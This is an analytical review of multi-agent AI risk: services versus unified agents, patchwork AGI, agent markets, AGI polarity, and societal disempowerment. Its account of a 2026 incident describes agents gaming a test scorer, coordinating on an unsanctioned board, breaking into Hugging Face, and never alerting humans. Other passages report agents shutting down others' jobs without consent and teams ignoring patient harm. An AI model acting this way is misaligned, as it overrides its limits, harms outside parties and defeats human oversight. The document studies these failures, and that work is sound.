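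Drexler replied by email that the supposed efficiency of a single agent was an "illusion of simplicity" created by hiding its mechanism in an opaque box. An agent that designs aircraft must do everything an aircraft-design service does, and somebody must also integrate that ability with all the others. He is right that the work doesn't disappear, but if training can find a good internal arrangement by itself, integration takes developers little effort, and the arrangement may work better than any they could have specified.

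Shah later separated two questions that the debate had mixed up. He and Drexler disagreed about the first, whether advanced systems will consist of visible parts or be opaque and tightly integrated. They may have been fairly close on the second, whether an integrated system would pursue long-term goals, since Shah thought it reasonable to expect systems that specialise in limited tasks and don't search for long-term plans. So a single model could win commercially without being the power-seeking agent of the classic threat model.

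A collection of services might also turn into an agent through ordinary business decisions. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on how another system carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The company could then combine the systems and tell them to "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threat models.

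Something would also have to choose and direct the services for each new task. Ngo argued that this overseer would need broad knowledge and the ability to follow long plans, and that an overseer with a harmful goal could use all the other services to achieve it. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from limited services too, but that leaves open whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one.

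Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, asked why someone wouldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and give both internet access. A dangerous agent might then appear almost as soon as the services were good enough, leaving little time to prepare defences. Shah suggested that long-term planning could be unusually hard to automate, but he agreed that Drexler's arguments did not settle the matter.

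Ngo also argued, less confidently, that single agents would be worth studying even if services came first, because agents might be much more dangerous. If agents carry a 50% risk of catastrophe and services a 5% risk, cutting the risk from agents by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting the risk from services by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. This argument holds only if the risk from agents is much larger, and it ignores how much effort each reduction would take.

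### What language models changed

Drexler reviewed his model in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought the world still looked like one of AI services, but conceded that a single language model could have broad abilities, which considerably weakened his claim that general agents would be too complex to be worth building. He also thought such agents might be easier to develop than he had expected, and that people would probably build them even though services made them less valuable.

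He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more useful or safer than an organisation of task-focused ones. He also pointed out that general ability makes specialisation easier. A company can turn the same model into a translator, a programmer or a critic by changing its instructions or training it a little more.

This keeps the services model accurate as a description of products, but it weakens the safety case. A translation system in 2019 couldn't write malicious code because it had never learned to. A general model working as a translator may well be able to, so the limits that made services attractive now depend on somebody enforcing them through instructions, further training and permissions.

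### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that human-level general ability might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. The paper calls this patchwork AGI and describes it as neglected, because most alignment methods assume that one developer will build a single general system and can test it before release.

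For example, a network of four agents could produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The first agent receives the request and asks the second to find company filings and market news. The third extracts the revenue and income figures, the fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results. Agents can have different abilities because developers give them different tools or different scaffolding, the surrounding program that guides a model through a task. Scaffolding that helps with accounting may hinder other tasks, so agents tend to specialise.

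Specialized agents are useful to one another only if they can communicate. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol let an agent find a tool or another agent and send it a request in a form it can handle. Tomašev and colleagues think these standards could matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. The network would stay sparse if connecting agents remained expensive, but if it became almost free, companies might add agents faster than anyone could build safeguards. General ability could then build up slowly, or appear suddenly when someone introduced a much better system for assigning tasks.

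The economic argument is that the best model costs too much for most jobs. Suppose a company has a million invoices to check, and a top model costs 10 cents per invoice while a specialized model costs 1 cent. Using the top model for everything costs $100,000. Sending every invoice to the specialized model, and then the hardest 2% to the top model, costs $12,000. These prices are invented, but a gap like this gives companies a strong reason to run many agents and a system that routes work between them.

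That is a good argument for expecting many agents, but a weaker one for expecting general intelligence to appear among them first. Using a less capable system where it was good enough saved the company money but gave it no ability that the top model lacked. A patchwork can overtake its best member only if the other agents can do things that member can't.

A network of agents could hire people for abilities it lacks, such as an engineer to inspect a bridge or a lawyer to judge a difficult clause. On a loose definition, any company whose staff use AI would count as a patchwork AGI, so Tomašev and colleagues consider who is in charge. The network qualifies in a weaker sense if the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work while people carry out narrow tasks. Such a network would not need robots or agents with every skill the work requires.

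Recognising a patchwork AGI would be hard, because no developer would announce it. The proposed signs are:

- The network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects.
- New collaborations between agents produce new kinds of ability at an increasing rate.
- A stable group of agents forms that exchanges a great deal of information and acts as a lasting "intelligence core".

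To check the first sign, an investigator has to know what the best member could do alone, which changes every few months. The network may also use far more computing power than the single agent it is compared with. The third sign seems easier to monitor, but a busy payroll system might look much the same from outside.

### When does a team beat a generalist?

Whether a network can outperform its members depends on how much it loses when work passes between them. If nothing is lost, five specialists who each succeed 95% of the time at their own step will finish a task that requires all five steps 77% of the time. A generalist who is 99% reliable on four steps but 60% reliable on the other will finish it 58% of the time. The team does better because no specialist is weak at their own step.

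But the five specialists must hand over their work four times. If each handoff fails 10% of the time, perhaps because a summary omits an important detail, the team falls behind the generalist.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists, perfect handoffs | 0.95^5 | 77% |
| One generalist | 0.99^4 × 0.60 | 58% |
| Five specialists, four risky handoffs | 0.95^5 × 0.90^4 | 51% |
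| Generalist who hires one specialist | 0.99^4 × 0.95 × 0.90^2 | 74% |

The team beats the generalist only if each handoff fails less than about 7% of the time. Even with perfect handoffs, the five specialists would lose if the generalist's reliability on its weak step rose from 60% to about 81%.

When handoffs are risky, the best arrangement is a generalist that delegates its weak step to a specialist, because the work then changes hands only twice. The network can still do more than any one member, but the generalist does most of the work and directs the specialist. Safety planners could reasonably treat it as a single powerful agent with a contractor.

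Teams can also do better on long tasks because a single agent may make more mistakes as the record of its earlier work grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this with a hypothetical agent checking a ledger, whose error rate rises from about 1% on the first transaction to 19% on the hundredth. On those numbers, one agent would get through ten transactions without an error about 84% of the time, compared with about 85% for a team that handed over after every five. At 100 transactions, the single agent would succeed about once in 50,000 attempts and the team about 16% of the time.

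Those error rates are illustrative, but Anchan and Sen also ran a ledger test with one model. They measured how quickly a single agent's performance deteriorated and how much each handoff hurt performance, and used these results to predict that teams would begin to outperform a single agent at a depth of ten steps. Teams did outperform a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. The experiment didn't test the crossover point, which would change for a model with a better memory for long records.

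Broader comparisons give mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with equal computing budgets. Teams ranged from 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which is easy to divide, to 70% worse on planning, where each step constrains the next. Adding agents generally reduced performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide, because the paper's statistical model explained little more than a third of the variation in performance.

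Some apparent successes of teamwork come from generating more reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts when both could generate the same amount of reasoning. However, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of small models could beat much larger models on tasks that made heavy use of tools, even when the larger models had the tools too. Kim and colleagues had found that teams tended to be at a disadvantage on such tasks, so the design of the team probably matters a lot. In Żywot and colleagues' experiments, performance depended mainly on the coordinating agent's capability, which suggests that even a patchwork of limited agents needs one fairly general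 member.

### The hypothesis against the models of 2026

When Tomašev and colleagues made their case, they could say that most models managed software tasks of less than three hours, but this was out of date by November 2026. METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than 13 times as long as three hours.

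A single agent can now do many tasks that once required a team, and Kim and colleagues found that teams help least where single agents already do well. General ability is therefore less likely to appear in a network long before it appears in one model. But developers will keep attempting longer tasks, so teams may continue to extend what the best models can do. A network would then stay somewhat ahead of its best member, and its lead might amount to months of progress rather than a separate route to AGI.

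Single models still have important gaps. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the task length estimated from benchmarks was 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times Google's figure.

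The patchwork hypothesis depends on agents having different gaps, so that they can cover for one another. In the worked example, the team succeeded because each specialist was good at something the generalist did badly. If every leading model has poor judgement about which research is worth doing, a team of five will probably have poor judgement too. Human experts could fill that gap, so the weaker version of the hypothesis, in which agents hire people, looks more plausible in 2026 than a purely artificial patchwork.

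The many-agent economy that Tomašev and colleagues describe doesn't depend on whether general intelligence could arise from many limited agents. Companies will run cheap agents for simple jobs no matter how capable the best model becomes, and those agents can interact in harmful ways without being generally intelligent.

### Are a thousand copies one agent?

A model that runs out of context during a long task can summarize its work, clear the context and continue from the summary. Most people would call this one agent taking notes. If the model sends the same summary to a second copy of itself, people tend to call this a multi-agent system, although the computation may be identical. Counting running programs is therefore a poor way to count agents.

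For the amount of work, copies count separately, because a thousand of them can read a thousand documents at once. For reliability, they count as far fewer. Suppose a model fails at a task 10% of the time, and the user can recognise a correct answer when one appears. If three copies failed independently, all three would fail only 0.1% of the time (0.1^3). Anchan and Sen consider a case where some failures come from a shared cause. If the copies' outcomes are identical half the time and independent otherwise, the chance that all *N* of them fail is

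0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1^*N*

With three copies, the failure rate is just over 5%, and even a million copies can't bring it below 5%. The remaining failures come from something the model gets wrong every time, and only a different model or a person is likely to catch them.

It is harder to count the goals in a group of copies, because they share whatever dispositions training gave them but may have different instructions, memories and permissions. One test is to ask what would change their behaviour. Retraining the underlying model would change all of them, while rewriting one copy's instructions would change only that copy. A thousand copies negotiating prices for a thousand customers act as many agents in those negotiations, but they might act as one if training had given them all a hidden preference for protecting the model they share.

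Using copies of one model in a group of agents can make cooperation easier but oversight weaker. Tomašev and colleagues note that it could reduce misalignment within the group, because its members are less likely to work against each other. That helps if the shared goal is good. Drexler relies on competing systems to expose one another's errors, and stresses that such checks require diversity. If a company uses the same model to write code, review it and monitor the reviewer, all three copies may miss the same errors.

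### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose managing agents through the markets in which they trade services. Agents would work in a partly closed environment, with controlled channels to the internet, banks and infrastructure. Each would have a digital identity linking it to a legal owner, and tamper-resistant records would show who had asked whom to do what. Before a risky job, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent check found it had acted maliciously or negligently. Trading would automatically slow or stop if activity surged.

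The market could also charge agents for the harm they cause one another. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone. The database could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low one for new, verifiable information.

Three further layers would support the market rules: minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and laws on liability and insurance. Tomašev and colleagues note that layered defence works best when the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated, which is a reason not to build the market's judges and monitors on the same model as its traders.

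A system of many limited agents may be easier to inspect than a single AGI, because inspectors can read messages between agents more easily than they can interpret the inside of a neural network. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, also favour splitting up abilities and permissions. For instance, an office assistant shouldn't combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted web pages and the freedom to send messages anywhere, because an attacker could plant instructions on a page that make the assistant send out the data. They acknowledge that useful and dangerous abilities can be hard to separate, and that a coordinator with unrestricted access would recreate the single powerful agent at a higher level.

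Agents in the closed market are valuable because they affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so is also a possible way out. Human approval of important actions would help, but agents could generate requests faster than people can read them. Companies might also prefer an open market where agents are cheaper and face fewer checks. The proposal therefore depends on governments or large customers making the safer market worth joining. Many of its tools also still need development.

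### Would many agents become one power?

Tomašev and colleagues want to limit how much power and computing any group of agents can accumulate, because a successful group could outcompete the rest and then resist correction. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study a more extreme version of this concern, which they call the polarity problem. They ask whether, if power-seeking AGIs appear, one of them will end up in control or several will survive.

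Their basic model compares three lengths of time. The lag is how far the second AGI is behind the first, the attack time is how long the first needs to disable its rival, and the defence time is how long the rival needs to protect itself. One AGI ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 20 days to prepare and a defence takes five. A rival that is ten days behind has its defence ready on day 15 and survives, but one that is 20 days behind is not ready until day 25, which is too late. The speed at which the AGIs develop does not affect this result, provided that it is the same for both.

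Even when the lag, attack and defence times are uncertain, the chance of a single winner can be close to 0% or 100%. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the lag averages ten times the attack time, and a single winner is almost guaranteed. In another, an attack takes about twice as long as the lag and defence is quick, and the chance of a single winner is only about 0.3%. They tentatively expect conditions to favour the attacker. In cyberattacks with modest resources, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so the defender has to find nearly all of them. Heavy investment can shift the balance towards defence, and more competing developers should mean shorter lags.

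The model fits rival AGIs better than a patchwork of limited agents, because its systems seek power and can permanently disable an undefended rival. A patchwork could become concentrated without any attack. Customers might all choose the same coordinating agent because it gives the best results, or a company might merge its services to save money. Ngo expected unified agents to eventually overtake collections of services because they would have a more efficient internal structure and a stronger drive to improve themselves. Competition law might slow this kind of concentration but would do little against a sudden attack.

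Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several surviving AGIs would be safer for humanity than one. If each AGI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single survivor gives people a 10% chance of a friendly outcome. In a large population, about a tenth would share those values, and people might protect themselves by joining coalitions, as small states do. They accept that prolonged conflict between AGIs could reverse this conclusion, because people might die as bystanders.

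The argument also depends on the AGIs being different from one another. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one of ten independently developed systems does is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). With ten copies of one model, it stays close to 10%, because they probably all share those values or all lack them. A world with many AGIs could therefore be almost as risky as a world with one if most of them came from the same few models. Even if the systems were developed independently, one friendly system might be unable to restrain nine others.

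## How groups of AI agents, firms and markets cause harm

A network of limited agents can do serious damage without becoming a patchwork AGI, even if none of its members is hostile or faulty. For example, two self-driving cars that each follow the rules they learned can block an ambulance if they learned different rules. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies such failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, for example as sellers in a market.

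### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. When the two had to clear a path together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only two. Both drivers were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Newer models could probably agree on a side if they had time to talk, but drivers often don't have that time.

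Hammond and colleagues illustrate conflict with GovSim, a test in which groups of language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on industrial pollution. Each agent gains by taking a little more, but the resource collapses if they all do. Of the 15 models tested, even the best kept the resource going only 54% of the time. These models are old, but more capable ones may not do better. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination, whereas a more capable agent with selfish instructions may just be better at taking more than its share. For instance, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and let its user decide later.

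Pricing software at German petrol stations has been cited as an example of collusion. Such software could keep prices high without any agreement. In a hypothetical case, two stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a profit of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €500. If one cuts its profit to 8 cents and wins all the customers, it earns €800, so competition pushes prices down. But if the other station's software matches every cut within minutes, the first station still sells 5,000 litres and earns only €400. Both programs can learn that cutting prices lowers their profits. They don't have to communicate to do this, so an investigator looking for a secret deal would find no evidence of one.

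### Why testing each member is not enough

Testing systems one at a time can miss harm that arises when they interact. Suppose a trading program sells when prices fall, and its sales push the price down a further 0.3% for every 1% fall. Tested alone, it turns a 1% fall into one of about 1.4% (1 + 0.3 + 0.09 and so on), which a regulator might accept. Three such programs in the same market push the price down a further 0.9% for every 1% fall, so the same shock becomes a 10% fall. With four, each round of selling is larger than the one before, and the price keeps falling until somebody stops the trading. Hammond and colleagues cite the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour, as a case of dangerous feedback.

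Groups of agents can also fail because their members are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents with identical instructions each chose between two services without seeing the others' choices. One service could complete six jobs and the other two. Shared evidence that the larger service was working made it the sensible choice for each agent, so checking the agents one at a time would have found nothing wrong. But when all nine chose it, they completed six jobs instead of the possible eight. If each had chosen at random, with an 81% chance of picking the larger service, they would have completed an average of 7.3.

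Testing the whole group could catch these problems, but only if the testers know its members in advance. A company can test its own team of agents before release, but nobody can do the same for a market whose members belong to hundreds of firms and change every day.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They accessed private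 repositories and database records before the company locked them out.

The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents had impossible tasks. The agents soon worked out how to generate the secret codes that would prove success. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any code they hadn't obtained in the intended way, so they wanted to learn how to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, an AI classifier labelled about 60 as having this main motive and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. No such scorer existed, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

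The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. They developed conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing jobs. Recruiters looked for agents whose time was nearly up and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own results but give the others useful information, and several agreed.

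Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and, in its words, "peers doing it". In a rare exception, an agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset and obeyed when another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

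The records were so long that METR's three investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. This weakens METR's account, and the investigators noticed that the model tended to describe the attackers' behaviour too charitably. The figures for how many agents took part are probably more reliable than those for motives, which depend more on interpretation.

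### One model or a group?

The incident can be read as the failure of a single model running in many copies. About 95% of the agents were copies of one OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They shared a willingness to cheat and a tendency to help their peers, and that tendency may have come from training some models to collaborate. They often understood messages that looked too cryptic for an outsider to follow, perhaps because they were so alike. If this reading is right, the incident resembles a correlated failure in a robot fleet, and the remedy is to train a model that admits when a task is impossible.

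On the other reading, the group failed in a way no member would have alone. METR thinks the agents reached several milestones that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. Some experiments produced results only after the agent running them had finished, so an agent working alone could not have learned from them. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack also rose from about 20% to more than 90% once one of them had confirmed a way in. However, METR is unsure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period it examined.

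The best way to distinguish between the readings would be to give the same model the same impossible tasks with no one to talk to, and count how often it attacks an outside company. METR couldn't do this, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model.

Some safety researchers complain that discussion of the incident gave too much weight to interpreting it as a problem with a single model. They think the field has long been fixated on a single powerful AI, so even writers who recognised a failure of coordination went on to discuss the risk of one model taking over. Research on groups of AI agents had predicted this kind of coordination and suggested precautions, including testing whole groups, monitoring for collusion and giving agents a way to report one another.

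The complaint is convincing where it concerns precautions. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. A reporting channel would also take little effort to add, and some of the few agents that thought of alerting a human saw no way to do it. The number of copies running together matters even if the model is to blame. If one agent in 10,000 would start such a board, 100 separate test runs would have a 1% chance of revealing this behavior, while 20,000 agents working at once would have an 86% chance of producing at least one board. In this case, agents independently founded two boards within about five hours.

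But the incident is weak evidence that groups of well-aligned agents would still be dangerous, because these agents knowingly ignored the limits of their task. A better test would take models that behave well alone and see how they behave together.

### When nobody checks the whole system

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, an agent had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agent could learn from the records of 400 patients, and the researchers tested its program on another 100, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal.

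No program could meet both targets in the instructions, which were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 of the 100 patients. Even if all 27 had sepsis, the total cost would be 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up for lower costs.

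The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one managing the project and eight writing separate parts of the program. They ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when the team wrote it than when the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and no more than about five for the weakest two. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A model's behaviour alone, or in one team, is therefore a poor guide to how another team of its copies will behave.

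Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and a single agent on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to others. Another AI model read the agents' records and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often, and these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Agents that noticed the harm often treated it as outside their assignment. Keeping to an assignment is usually a good habit, since an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work without permission can also cause trouble. The explanation fitted the results of the news task less well, consistently accounting for part of the gap in only one model.

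Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required of the whole system, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Either change alone had uneven results. Together, they raised the share of cases caught in the sepsis task by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, but on the news task they still left one model eight points short of the single agent.

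The study tested only Claude models, and it treats the single agent's choice as the right one, though a hospital manager might balance lives and money differently. But often nobody had checked what the finished program did to patients, so the teams' choices didn't come from a considered judgement that cost mattered more.

### Separate agents for separate people

The coders in that experiment shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied the more common situation in which each person has their own agent and the agents share something scarce. They tested up to five models from three companies in 77 scenarios, usually 20 times each, and compared a team of separate agents with one coordinator serving everybody.

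The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when separate agents could message one another. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible, and the third shows how often the clinic both saw an urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the displaced patient.

| Shared resource | Separate agents | One coordinator | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 30% | 64% | A lead that ranks jobs by value |
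| Queue for adding code before a deadline | 81% | 92% | Telling every agent the priority order |
| Clinic's appointment calendar | 71% | 84% | Stricter rules for booking urgent patients |

Larger teams were often passive. As the number of agents sharing the computing budget grew from four to 16, the share that did anything fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT and Qwen agents also shut down or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. These takeovers usually accompanied higher total scores, so a group can look more efficient because some of its members act without others' consent.

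Letting agents communicate didn't always help. In the clinic, for all but one model, agents that could use only shared notes and the calendar did at least as well as those that could also exchange messages. In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Somebody almost always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had the request in view when ordering only about half to two-thirds of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked ordering until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5's team honoured 73% of the requests, compared with 46% when rerun without the rule.

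The comparison favours the coordinator because it sees everyone's needs at once, and people may have good reasons not to give one agent that much information or control. Separate agents can also outperform the coordinator, as Opus 5's did with the stricter booking rules, succeeding 95% of the time. Whoever runs the shared system could probably fix most of these failures. But as Paliskara and colleagues point out, a system that arises by itself may have nobody who can appoint a lead or set the rules.

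### Can a group be to blame?

If hundreds of firms' agents together cause a crash or a shortage, each firm may truthfully say that its own agent followed its instructions. Sometimes an organisation is at fault even though no individual in it is. *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, argues that an organised group is itself an agent if it forms beliefs, has goals and acts on them reasonably consistently. Such a group can hold positions that most of its members reject. Suppose three directors agree that their company should launch an AI product only if it is safe and customers will buy it. One director believes both, one believes only that it is safe, and one believes only that customers will buy it. If the board votes on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one and the company launches the product, although two of the three directors think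 it should not.

| | Is it safe? | Will customers buy it? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority answers yes to each question, but a majority also opposes the launch. To be consistent, the board has to go against one of these majorities. If it votes on the two questions and acts on the answers, the company will launch a product that two of its three directors oppose. Someone who interviewed the directors, or tested the AI systems that replaced them, couldn't predict the launch without also knowing the rule for combining their votes.

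List and Pettit conclude that such groups can bear responsibility themselves, much as the law already lets people sue a company. A market doesn't normally qualify, because it has no procedure for reaching a decision or keeping its positions consistent. The Hugging Face attackers are a borderline case. They had a common aim, coordinators and a system of vetoes, but some ignored requests to pause, and one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead.

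### The production web

In the 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a kind of harm that requires neither a rogue AI nor a group agent. Critch attributed it to robust agent-agnostic processes, which are hard to divert (robust) and lead to much the same result whoever fills the roles in them (agent-agnostic).

Critch illustrates this with a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software soon does most of the managers' work, and firms that keep people in charge fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade mostly with one another, faster than any person can follow. People initially welcome the cheap goods and rising share prices. Each firm tries to maximise production in its own industry, and none is responsible for protecting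 human life as a whole. By the time people realise that the web is harming their long-term interests, they depend on it for basic needs and can't shut it down. It gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until nobody can survive.

Replacing the people in charge might not help, as a simple example shows. Two firms each earn 10 if both keep human review of their AI systems' decisions. If only one drops it, that firm earns 12 and the other earns 6. If both drop it, accidents reduce each firm's earnings to 8. Each firm earns more by dropping review whatever its rival does (12 instead of 10, or 8 instead of 6), although both would earn more if both kept it. A conscientious chief executive can refuse to drop review, but if the rival drops it, the executive's firm will earn half as much as the rival and may not last. A fine of 3 for dropping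 review would make keeping it more profitable for both firms, whoever runs them.

Aligning each firm's AI with its owners would probably make the production web less likely, but wouldn't rule it out. An aligned AI would warn the owners that the water was running out, and they could tell it to stop. This would help a great deal with dangers that owners want to avoid. It would help less if the damage fell mainly on people who own nothing, or on future generations, because owners might decide that the profits were worth it. Each firm would also still have an incentive to wait for a competitor to stop first, although aligned AI could help rivals negotiate and monitor a binding agreement.

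### Gradual disempowerment

Critch's story concentrates on firms. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend the idea to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and spread ideas.
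2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all these roles.
3. Competition pushes firms and states to make the substitution, even if many of their members dislike it.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people lose the power that came from being able to strike, resign or refuse an order.
5. The losses reinforce one another. Wealth from automated firms buys political influence, governments write rules that favour further automation, and AI-made culture makes the changes seem normal. Eventually people can't reverse them.

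The argument depends most on its fourth step. People could keep their voting rights and property on paper and still lose control of the government. Kulveit and colleagues share Binder's worry that rulers can ignore people they no longer need, but in their argument no ruler has to intend this outcome. If workers provide 80% of a government's revenue, a general strike threatens most of its budget, but if they provide only 5%, the government can wait for the strike to end.

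The argument doesn't show that people would lose their rights whenever they stopped being economically useful. Many societies support pensioners and disabled people who can't work, though these groups have working relatives and fellow citizens who vote. Nobody knows how well such protection would last if it had to cover almost everyone.

### Agents, or conditions under which agents act?

When a government bans a profitable practice, firms may respond by moving abroad or finding a loophole. The firms search for these alternatives, and competition itself has no beliefs or plans, even if it seems to pursue a goal. By List and Pettit's standard, neither the production web nor gradual disempowerment is an agent, although each contains many agents, some of which are groups.

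One can change what an agent does by informing it, persuading it, retraining it or shutting it down. None of these works on competitive pressure, which changes only when somebody alters the pay-offs or the rules, as the fine did in the example of the two firms. A threat model should therefore treat such a process as a condition, not as an artificial agent.

A market can be dangerous without being an agent, as a drought can. A safety researcher can ask what goals a superintelligent program has and whether developers can correct it. Those questions don't help with a market, and anyone who treats a market as a scheming opponent will recommend the wrong defences. The useful subjects are competition law, liability, taxation and international agreements.

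A production web would become a group agent if its automated firms merged under a common plan or set up a shared system to decide who produces what. A regulator could watch for this by checking whether the firms had begun to follow joint decisions that went against their separate interests.

### Would societies notice and resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička argues that the feedback in both only makes matters worse, because harm never provokes a response that slows the process.

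The critique identifies social mechanisms that could produce such a response. People act on their interpretation of events, so a wave of redundancies blamed on AI can create a political movement even if bad management was the real cause. Movements also provoke countermovements, so workers and investors who depend on AI companies might defend them against people who have lost their jobs. Institutions differ too, so the European Union, China and the United States may adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely.

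Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. These examples show that people resist, but Jedlička accepts that the direct impact was often short-lived. Today's opponents may be better placed because many are skilled professionals who know how to organise. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI.

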